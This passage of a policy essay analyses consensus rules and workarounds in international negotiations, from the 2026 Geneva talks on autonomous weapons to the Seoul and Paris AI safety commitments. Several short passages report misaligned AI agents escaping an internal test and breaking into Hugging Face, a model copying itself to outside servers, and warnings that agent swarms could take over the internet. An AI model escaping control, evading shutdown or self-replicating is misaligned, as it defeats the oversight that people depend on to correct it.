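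A government can strengthen its position further by pointing to opposition at home. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game in which negotiators have to satisfy both foreign governments and the people at home who must approve the deal. He called the deals that would win approval at home the win-set. Agreement is possible only where all the parties' win-sets overlap, so a negotiator with a small one can say, truthfully or not, that the others have to make the concessions. American presidents can say this believably because a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999.

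In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), Fritz Scharpf explained why policies made by consensus become outdated as conditions change. He examined German federalism and the European Community, where member governments had to agree almost unanimously and the old policy continued if they failed to. European farm subsidies, for example, kept producing expensive surpluses because the countries that gained from them could block reform. Governments could not easily change the decision rule either, since that needed the same agreement. An AI treaty with this design might still use its 2026 thresholds in 2030 because one state that liked them had refused every update.

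### The majority for a weapons treaty

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons lets states add protocols, each on one kind of weapon. They adopted the fifth and latest in 2003. Since 2014 they have also discussed autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) treats every passage as provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state that disliked one paragraph could therefore hold up all the others. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). But Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty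 talks*, reports that American and Russian representatives had pushed to weaken it by deleting or diluting widely supported provisions.

Magnus Løvold's newsletter is the most detailed source on these talks, but it relies partly on unnamed diplomats and belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, both in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years. His draft still required a protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

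The size of the majority depends on the question. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge negotiations on "an instrument", which could be binding or voluntary. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted no. At the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots recorded 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up 77% of its membership.

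### Six days in Geneva

Russia used its veto before delegates reached the discussion of weapons. It wanted to limit when observers could speak, mainly to target the European Union, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. On 12 and 13 November, two smaller meetings under the convention ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would let observers speak only in one slot at the end of the day, and it wanted an assurance that the whole slot would end if any state complained that observers were being political. Ireland called this "a prospective veto", according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). The United States also objected to Russia's terms.

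The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda too (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Delegates carried on informally to get round the veto, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays reporting by Politico and NPR. Observers, including the European Union, had to stay outside. Russia thus got more than the limits it had asked for, without winning a vote or conceding anything on weapons. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office had warned of this kind of "disproportionate leverage" in an article that Løvold quotes.

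Early in the week a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year. The table shows the mandate at each stage from Schialer's draft to the final text. Most of the details come from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

| When | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol |
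| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" codifying existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol; then a partly binding instrument, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
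| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

Nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" was. By two in the morning, supporters of a treaty had already given up any promise that the result would be binding, but Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were then removed.

The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Any one state can object to that decision too.

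### Russia, the United States and the quieter objectors

Russia argued that existing humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. The United States, which had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, wanted voluntary norms and, according to Stanciuc, proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

Russia objected most visibly, but a treaty would probably have failed even without its opposition, because the American position alone was enough to stop one. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, which suggests that some governments could leave Russia to block a treaty. The supporters were divided. France wanted a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

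The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said Moscow had sent no instructions that allowed "negotiations" of any kind, and delegates said quietly that Russia was playing a two-level game. This is a poor example of Putnam's theory of such games, because a president cannot order the Senate to ratify a treaty, whereas the Russian government could have sent its delegation new instructions at any time that week. The other side still made the concessions, which is the effect Putnam described.

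Russia's conduct looks partly like obstruction, especially over the agenda, which had nothing to do with weapons. But Russia's stated position was that there should be no new law, and none of the concessions gave it that, so its refusals could also reflect real disagreement. Either way, the states that wanted a treaty had more to lose than Russia if the conference failed. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that some of them, including Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

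### What carries over to extinction risk

The Geneva talks were about weapons, not the risk of human extinction from AI. No delegation was asked to limit frontier models, so the result is not evidence of how many states would support such limits.

The incentives also differ, because an autonomous weapon mostly harms other countries' people, while losing control of AI could harm a government's own. A government that feared this would have less reason to block a precaution than Russia had in Geneva, but one without that fear could still block it as Russia did.

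These tactics would work on any subject, including AI. A state could hold up the agenda of an AI conference over an unrelated war, or accept a testing standard only in exchange for a weaker verb in the text. Delegates would be just as afraid of going home without an agreement. Delay would probably matter more for AI, because at METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year mandate like the one in Geneva.

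### Thirty years at the Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament, also in Geneva, has 65 members and decides by consensus. It produced the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and then drafted the treaty banning nuclear tests. India blocked the test ban there in 1996, and the treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly. The Conference has been deadlocked since then and has negotiated no other treaty.

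The failures have continued because the same few disputes come back every year, not because of bad luck. If a new text came up each year and every member independently had a 99% chance of accepting it, each text would have a 52% chance of success. The probability of thirty failures in a row would then be below one in three billion.

The longest-running one concerns a ban on producing uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. For years China wanted talks on weapons in space at the same time, and the United States refused. In May 2009 the members agreed on a programme of work that included the ban. Pakistan joined that consensus but then prevented the talks from starting, because it feared that a ban on future production would lock in India's larger stockpile. The programme lapses at the end of each year, so the members had to agree on a new one in 2010, and Pakistan objected again.

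At the weapons conference in 2026, Pakistan was on the other side, telling delegates that they faced "one defining decision that makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Governments tend to resent the veto in one forum and depend on it in another, which makes it very hard to abolish.

The consensus rule does not fully explain the Conference's deadlock, because its members agreed on chemical weapons under the same rule, though they have produced nothing since. The Cold War had just ended, and Washington and Moscow both wanted to get rid of their stocks. A consensus rule does not cause major powers to disagree, but when they do, it prevents everyone else from proceeding.

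### The case for consensus

Defenders of consensus argue that rules on weapons are useful only if the states that make the weapons follow them. Their argument is strong because, under international law, a treaty normally binds only the states that join it. If the majority in Geneva had been able to outvote Russia and the United States, it could have adopted a stronger text, but neither country would have had to accept it. On this view, a state that vetoes a text would have refused to accept it under any voting rule.

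The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence for this argument. The United States and Russia had by far the largest declared stocks. Both joined, accepted international inspections, and had destroyed everything they declared by July 2023, though Western governments accuse Russia of using undeclared nerve agents after joining. A treaty without these two countries would not have covered most of the world's chemical weapons.

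Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the 2026 conference, made a similar case for its outcome. Its foreign ministry called the new mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Tired negotiators told NPR that the deal was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function (*Killer robots*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). All of them had helped to run or negotiate the process.

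Readers can check their claim against the experts' earlier instructions. A report by the GGE on LAWS (2022) quotes the 2021 decision, and the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* quotes the 2023 decision.

| Year of decision | The experts' task |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
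| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The goal has become more definite each time, so Switzerland is right that there was a step forward. The United States also got two years of talks instead of five, and the new mandate does not limit the talks to voluntary guidelines. A mandate to "elaborate" something can also produce a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was drafting a convention, while the weapons experts still don't know whether they are writing law, just as they didn't in 2021. "Significant" seems too strong a word for that much progress in five years.

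There is also little sign that keeping the major powers in the talks has changed what they do. After more than a decade of talks, armies are deploying autonomous weapons in battle, including in Ukraine, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The talks may have discouraged some uses without anyone knowing. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which also wants the major powers to accept limits, said it "regrets" the conference's failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

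A better test of consensus will come in 2028. If Russia and the United States accept a binding protocol that they would not have joined if other states had written it, the years of concessions will have been worth something. If they ask for another mandate, the case for consensus will be much weaker.

Even a successful result would justify a veto only for states whose participation is essential, but a consensus rule gives one to every state. Limits on frontier models would need the United States and China under any voting rule. Russia has no developer close to the frontier, but under a consensus rule it could still block those limits, or the agenda, over a quarrel with the European Union.

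## Majority votes, opt-outs and smaller coalitions

When one state blocks a treaty that most others want, the others can look for ways to proceed without its agreement. Governments have found several, on subjects from landmines to shipping. None of these can make an unwilling state join, so the results depend on how much the other states can achieve without it.

### Taking the text to a vote

In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a UN conference that required consensus. Five days later its supporters put the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty took effect in December 2014.

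More than 110 states have joined the Arms Trade Treaty since its adoption in 2013. China abstained from the vote but joined in 2020, which shows that a state may later accept a treaty it did not vote for. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, but the Senate never approved it and President Trump renounced the signature in 2019. Russia, one of the largest arms exporters, has not joined.

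This method works when negotiators have a finished text and only a few states object. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have enough votes to pass one, but they haven't finished the text yet. Because every member has one vote, the Assembly could also adopt a treaty on frontier AI without the support of any state that hosts a leading developer, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

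### Leaving the forum

Supporters of a treaty can also negotiate it among themselves. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum for the 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, restricted landmines but could not agree to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Governments wrote the text in Oslo, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea, failed to get it and stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

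Members of the mine ban have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost ended, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave. They feared an attack by Russia, which was free to use mines, and no longer thought it was safe to keep the ban themselves.

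An AI treaty without the leading developer states would face this problem from the start. A country can give up mines and still defend itself with other weapons. If it gives up frontier AI while its rivals keep developing it, it may have no substitute, and it would still be exposed to any accident they cause.

### Making silence count as consent

Under a silence procedure, a body adopts a text unless a member objects by a deadline. The General Assembly used one in 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting. Its president circulated drafts and gave members at least 72 hours to object. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on the pandemic this way on 2 April, while a competing Russian draft failed because other states objected.

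Every state keeps its veto under this procedure, but has to use it before the deadline. That helps when a government is indifferent or its ministry is slow to send instructions, but a determined opponent can still block the decision. For AI, the procedure would suit routine decisions, such as replacing an outdated test, better than the initial decision to require testing.

An opt-out rule weakens the veto, because a state that objects normally exempts only itself. Governments switched to such a rule for safety at sea in 1974. Under the previous convention, from 1960, amendments needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and governments were so slow to accept them that those agreed between 1966 and 1973 never took effect. Under the 1974 convention, an amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage,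 object first. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this rule to pass new security requirements for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and which became binding in July 2004.

The states that matter most can still opt out. In 2024 members of the World Health Organization adopted amendments to their rules on health emergencies. The amendments bind every member that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected them in July 2025, two months before they took effect for most other countries. An opponent can also delay a measure before the opt-out period begins. In October 2025, after heavy American pressure, governments at the International Maritime Organization voted 57 to 49 to postpone for a year a decision on charging ships for their emissions.

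### Letting a majority change the numbers

The parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer went further and gave up the right to opt out of one kind of decision. If they can't reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. The two thirds must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit then binds every party within months, without ratification.

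The parties to the Montreal Protocol have never needed to vote. In 2007 they agreed to phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of ozone-destroying chemicals, ten years earlier than planned, and the change became binding in May 2008. The possibility of a vote probably helped, since a state that refused every compromise risked being outvoted. Adding a new group of chemicals, however, requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. They agreed on one in 2016, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

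An AI treaty could use the same division. States would decide once, by ratification, which abilities to measure and what duties follow. A majority could then move the thresholds as models changed, so no single government could block an update. The United States and China would probably insist that any majority include both of them, which would restore a veto for only those two states.

### Rough consensus

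The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that computers use to communicate, has no formal membership and avoids voting. To gauge support, a chair may ask people in a meeting to hum for or against a proposal. The chair then judges whether the group has reached "rough consensus", meaning that it has considered every serious objection, even if some objectors remain unsatisfied. Chairs weigh objections by their technical merit, not by how many people raise them, so one engineer with a sound objection can stop a proposal that a hundred others like.

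In 2016 representatives of some financial companies objected to the next version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic because it removed a method they used to inspect traffic inside their own data centres. The group developing the protocol discussed the objection, kept the change and published the standard in 2018. A European standards body then published a variant that met the companies' needs.

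The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) can adopt standards by rough consensus, overruling some objections, because nobody has to use them. Diplomats have occasionally tried something similar. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, declared the final texts adopted over Bolivia's objection, arguing that consensus did not mean unanimity. Her decision stood because the other governments supported her and Bolivia was a small emitter. If China had objected, the text would have been of little use. Rough consensus could help specialists choose AI tests, but it cannot settle whether a state must stop its companies from training a model.

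### How the test ban froze

A treaty that gets past a veto during negotiations can face another at ratification. In 1996, supporters of the nuclear test ban treaty took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states, which all had nuclear power or research reactors, ratify it. India, one of the 44, had already said it would not sign.

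By 2025, 178 states had ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it could not enter into force because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires were missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified it, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023.

| Treaty | Who has to ratify before it takes effect | Adopted | In force |
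|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force |
| Landmine ban | Any 40 states | September 1997 | March 1999 |
| Kyoto climate protocol | 55 parties, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | December 1997 | February 2005 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Any 50 states | April 2013 | December 2014 |

If each of 44 named states independently has a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them do is 10%. If any 40 are enough, the chance of success is 93%. The real chance in 1996 of all 44 ratifying was below 10%, because everyone knew that India would refuse.

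The negotiators included the list because Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up nuclear testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. A treaty that takes effect without a feared rival may also lose members later, as the landmine ban did.

The test ban has still had some effect. Its organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors that detected all six North Korean tests, and no other country is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion this century. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

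A frontier AI treaty could require the United States and China by name to ratify before it takes effect, because a treaty without them would leave out most of the danger. Drafters should be much more reluctant to name anyone else. A rule based on the ratifying states' share of the world's frontier computing power, like the Kyoto Protocol's rule on emissions, would adapt better if the leading states changed. But it can give one state great bargaining power. After the United States abandoned Kyoto in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia.

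### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance avoided vetoes by not asking delegates to adopt anything. The resolution that created it provided for discussions, followed by a summary from the two co-chairs. Governments don't negotiate or sign such a summary, so they can't block it line by line.

Governments probably would not have agreed to the dialogue if it had been required to produce an agreed text. The resolution had to pass by consensus, and some governments, especially the American one, did not want the UN to make rules for AI. Delegates also had only two days. If they had needed an agreed text, they would have spent the months beforehand fighting over its wording, and a state could have held up the conference much as Russia did in Geneva in November. But because they had no text to negotiate, governments could say what they wanted without revealing what they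 would concede.

On 6 and 7 July 2026, every government could discuss AI governance together for the first time in a forum mandated by the General Assembly. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The scientific panel presented its preliminary report there.

The written statements show how little the governments had in common. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. EJIL: Talk! also found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI development from endangering peace or security. The recurring theme was access to AI and the ability to set conditions on it. According to the article, this is the subject most likely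 to lead to commitments.

When a conference produces no agreed text, reports can easily overstate its outcome. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the Dialogue itself had called for such a system, but the article went on to describe speeches and discussions. UN Secretary-General Guterres, for example, said that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust" and put safety first, especially for children.

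The Dialogue therefore produced a record of positions, a large audience for the panel's findings and a date for the next meeting, in New York in May 2027. Under the resolution, the co-chairs are to consult governments later on "common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance. States will then have wording to argue about, and the veto will probably return.

### The Call for Control

Some leaders did not wait, and on 21 September, during the General Assembly's high-level week, the Finnish president's office published their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region get access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members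 to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The list that Finland's president published that day has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The call stayed open to other leaders. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission.

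The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* also listed South Korea among the countries that had not signed, and warned against treating a missing signature as opposition. The warning was right, because Britain, France and Japan signed a similar text seven weeks later.

The signatories asked for a lot, mostly from others. They did not say which of them would make testing compulsory at home, or by when. Few of their countries have a developer near the frontier, so a strict rule would burden them much less than the United States or China.

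### The Paris Declaration

Companies were among those who signed the text from President Macron's meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government calls it the Paris Declaration. The official lists of signatories differ, and so do the published counts.

The earlier list is in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which notes that the declaration was open to new endorsements. The later one is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

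| | Prime Minister of Canada, 9 November | Government of the Netherlands, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 6: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | 9: the same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | 10: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | 9: the same, without Sakana AI |
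| Civil society | 4: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

New signatures explain why the later list has more governments, but not why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is missing from it. The wording also differs. Unlike the Canadian version, the Dutch and French versions include verification among the areas that urgently need results.

The signatories made three sets of commitments:

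- They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They will publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold tests and their results.
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will install ways to shut down a model, including during training and internal use.
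- Governments and companies will share information on serious incidents and work on early warning. Governments will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers and protect them from retaliation.

The promise to install shutdown mechanisms is the most concrete, because an outsider with access could check whether they exist and work. Unlike most product rules, it also covers models that a company uses only internally. But developers promised it only for operations "within their control". That excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and would exclude a model that had copied itself to someone else's servers. The signatories acknowledged the danger that users can strip safeguards from open models, but promised nothing specific about it.

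Other promises have large gaps. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company could argue that it already does enough. All signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this promise has no effect where no such standards exist.

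The September call had asked for mandatory testing. The Paris language was softer, probably in part because the companies there were signing promises about their own conduct. It is hard to be sure, because the two groups of governments also differed. Only five of the call's 20 countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) are also on the Paris list of 10 November. Germany and Spain are among those absent.

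*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although US Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions. At the end of September, after a White House meeting, several leading AI and technology firms had already signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

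CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris text lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. In an earlier piece, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, CeSIA called for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to help establish common red lines and check that developers respect them. It argued that voluntary principles end up abandoned, circumvented or ignored.

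The critics are right that no signatory faces a penalty for breaking its commitments and that there is no threshold at which anyone must stop. But an inspection agency was hardly an option in November. OpenAI and Anthropic would have been much less likely to accept inspections that did not apply to Google, and no government in the room could have imposed them on all three. A better comparison is the Seoul summit of 2024, where companies made their own safety commitments and ministers promised to work on thresholds. The Paris text adds little to that on limits and somewhat more on shutdown, whistleblowers and publishing results.

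### Wide membership or demanding terms

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned in a 1996 paper that states often keep agreements because those agreements demand little. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway, and suggested that supporters could get a deeper agreement by leaving out the states most likely to break it. The remaining members could then set and enforce a stricter standard, which might more than make up for the smaller membership. This would also explain why large agreements are often shallow.

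Whether a small, strict group is better than a large, lenient one depends on where the danger comes from. In this invented example, stricter terms attract fewer states, and the United States and China accept only the mildest terms.

| Strictness, from 0 to 10 | States that join | States × strictness | Share of frontier AI covered | Share × strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 300 | 100% | 2.0 |
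| 5 | 80 | 400 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 9 | 20 | 180 | 2% | 0.2 |

Frontier AI is concentrated in a few places, so the mild agreement does four times as much as the next one when the table is weighted by AI instead of by number of states. If every state contributed equally to the danger, the middle option would be best, because its stricter terms would more than make up for losing 70 members. Given this concentration, a group can leave out a hundred states with no frontier developers and still be effective, but not if it leaves out two states that have them.

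In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to get both wide membership and demanding terms. Members would adopt a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A government would join because staying out would cost it more. In his simulations of 15 world regions, coalitions without a penalty fell apart because each region did better by leaving the effort to others. With a small tariff, most regions joined a club with a moderate carbon price. Tariffs worked much less well when the carbon price was very high, because staying out was then cheaper than joining.

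The same comparison applies to an AI developer. If a coalition's markets bring in 25% of the developer's revenue and the coalition's safety rules would cost it 3%, the developer should comply. If those markets bring in only 2%, it should leave them. If the coalition demands a halt that would cost the developer 60% of its revenue, it should leave even if the markets bring in 25%. A coalition can use access to its markets to get developers to test and report, but probably not to halt.

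A tariff on steel also raises money for the country that charges it, but banning an AI model deprives a country's own hospitals, banks and armed forces of a tool that their foreign competitors still have. The better the model, the more the ban hurts, so a developer may doubt that the coalition will go through with it. Nordhaus wanted trade law to forbid retaliation against club members. An AI club would have no such protection, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules harmed American technology companies.

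### What a coalition can do without the leading developers

The EU can use access to its market to regulate companies based elsewhere. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers general AI models in the EU, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A code of practice, which IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025) describes as a voluntary tool, helps these companies comply with the Act. Google signed the code in 2025 but stayed out of the Paris Declaration a year later. Meta refused to sign even the code, but the Act still applies to it. The Act therefore covers both of the large American companies that declined Macron's invitation.

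A company can respond by keeping a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with an AI model that could interpret images. That protects Europeans from some misuse of the product, but not from a loss of control that begins elsewhere. Controlling market access also gives Europe little influence over a model that its developer never sells. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an internal OpenAI test, which did not depend on sales in Europe.

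Chip supply looks like stronger leverage. The Netherlands, which signed both texts, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Japan, which signed in Paris, supplies essential equipment and materials. In theory, the two countries could slow every frontier developer.

In practice they would find it very hard to use this power against the United States. ASML depends on American technology, including the light source in its most advanced machines. Its largest customers, chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, would suffer first. The Netherlands and Japan also rely on American military protection. So far the pressure has come from Washington, which persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's best machines from China. Even a complete stop to sales would take years to have its full effect, because chipmakers would keep using the machines they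 already own.

Shared testing requires much less political courage. Governments that run the same tests on the same model can compare results, and those without their own specialists can use the findings. The Paris signatories want to build on an existing network of government testing bodies. Anyone can test an open-weight model, including the many Chinese ones, without asking its developer. Testing a closed model requires the developer's permission, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised some access. A worrying result could influence buyers and insurers, and it would also be available to governments that had not signed any agreement.

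If testers in London or Paris found that an American model could evade every attempt to shut it down, their governments could keep it off their markets and warn Washington, but they could not order the company to stop using it. A developer that disliked the findings could also give the testers less access next time, unless a law in its own country prevented it.

To get such a law or a treaty, the coalition still has to persuade the American and Chinese governments. According to Stanciuc, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain takes over the G20 presidency. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, all of which stayed out of the September call and the Paris Declaration. It decides by consensus, and the American government has already asked it not to govern AI.

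## Conditional commitments, treaties and verification

A small coalition cannot make the leading AI developers slow down, but the developers might choose to if each could promise to slow down only if the others did. Such a promise is a conditional commitment, which takes effect only when a stated event occurs or enough others make the same promise.

### Signing without going first

In an assurance game, the risk is in going first. A conditional commitment removes that risk because a developer that signs has no obligations until enough others have signed.

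Suppose five developers will each slow down if enough of the five, including themselves, do the same. A requires at least two, B and C require three, and D and E require all five. Nobody will go first, since even A needs one other developer to join it. If all five sign commitments on these terms, every condition is met and they all slow down.

If a developer refuses to sign, an administrator can work out who is still bound. The administrator starts with the developers that signed, removes any whose commitment requires a higher total, and recounts until no more drop out.

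| Who refuses | Who then drops out | Who slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | All five |
| E | D | A, B and C |
| B | D and E, then C, then A | Nobody |
| A | D and E, then B and C | Nobody |

If E refuses, D also drops out because four participants are too few for it, but A, B and C remain because three is enough for each of them. Losing A or B is much worse, because the others then drop out one after another. Organisers who spend all their effort on the most reluctant developer may be neglecting the ones whose departure would cause the others to leave.

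Setting a good example would not achieve the same thing. If A slowed down unconditionally, B would count only A and itself and keep racing, and so would C.

Developers can also misstate their conditions. Suppose B would accept three but demands five to put pressure on E. If E refuses anyway, nobody slows down.

This kind of contract helps less in a prisoner's dilemma. Every developer still has a reason to sign, but each gains by cheating once the contract takes effect, so the others need a reliable way to detect cheating and penalties for it.

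The wording of the condition matters too. Before the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, the European Union offered to cut its emissions by 30% instead of 20% by 2020 if other developed countries made comparable efforts. "Comparable" had no agreed meaning, and the EU, which judged whether the condition had been met, never raised its target.

### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

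By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. xAI published a draft on time, then missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but they have a much harder time judging whether it would give up a model, because each company sets its own thresholds, runs or commissions its own tests, and can rewrite its framework.

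The Seoul promise depends on danger, not on what rivals do, so it would put a company at the greatest disadvantage when a competitor was close behind. Two companies later made their own commitments depend partly on competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It promised instead to delay development if it was leading the race and its leaders saw a significant risk of catastrophe. The revised commitments were weaker, but they were probably a more honest description of what the companies would do.

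### The slowdowns of September 2026

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He proposed pacing frontier AI development, with outsiders confirming that companies took enough time to make their models safe.

Anthropic committed unconditionally to only one part of Amodei's plan, giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. Amodei made the rest conditional on what others did. Limits on the rate of progress would require companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with government support where the law impeded this. A global slowdown would require authoritarian governments to take part and a way to verify that they did.

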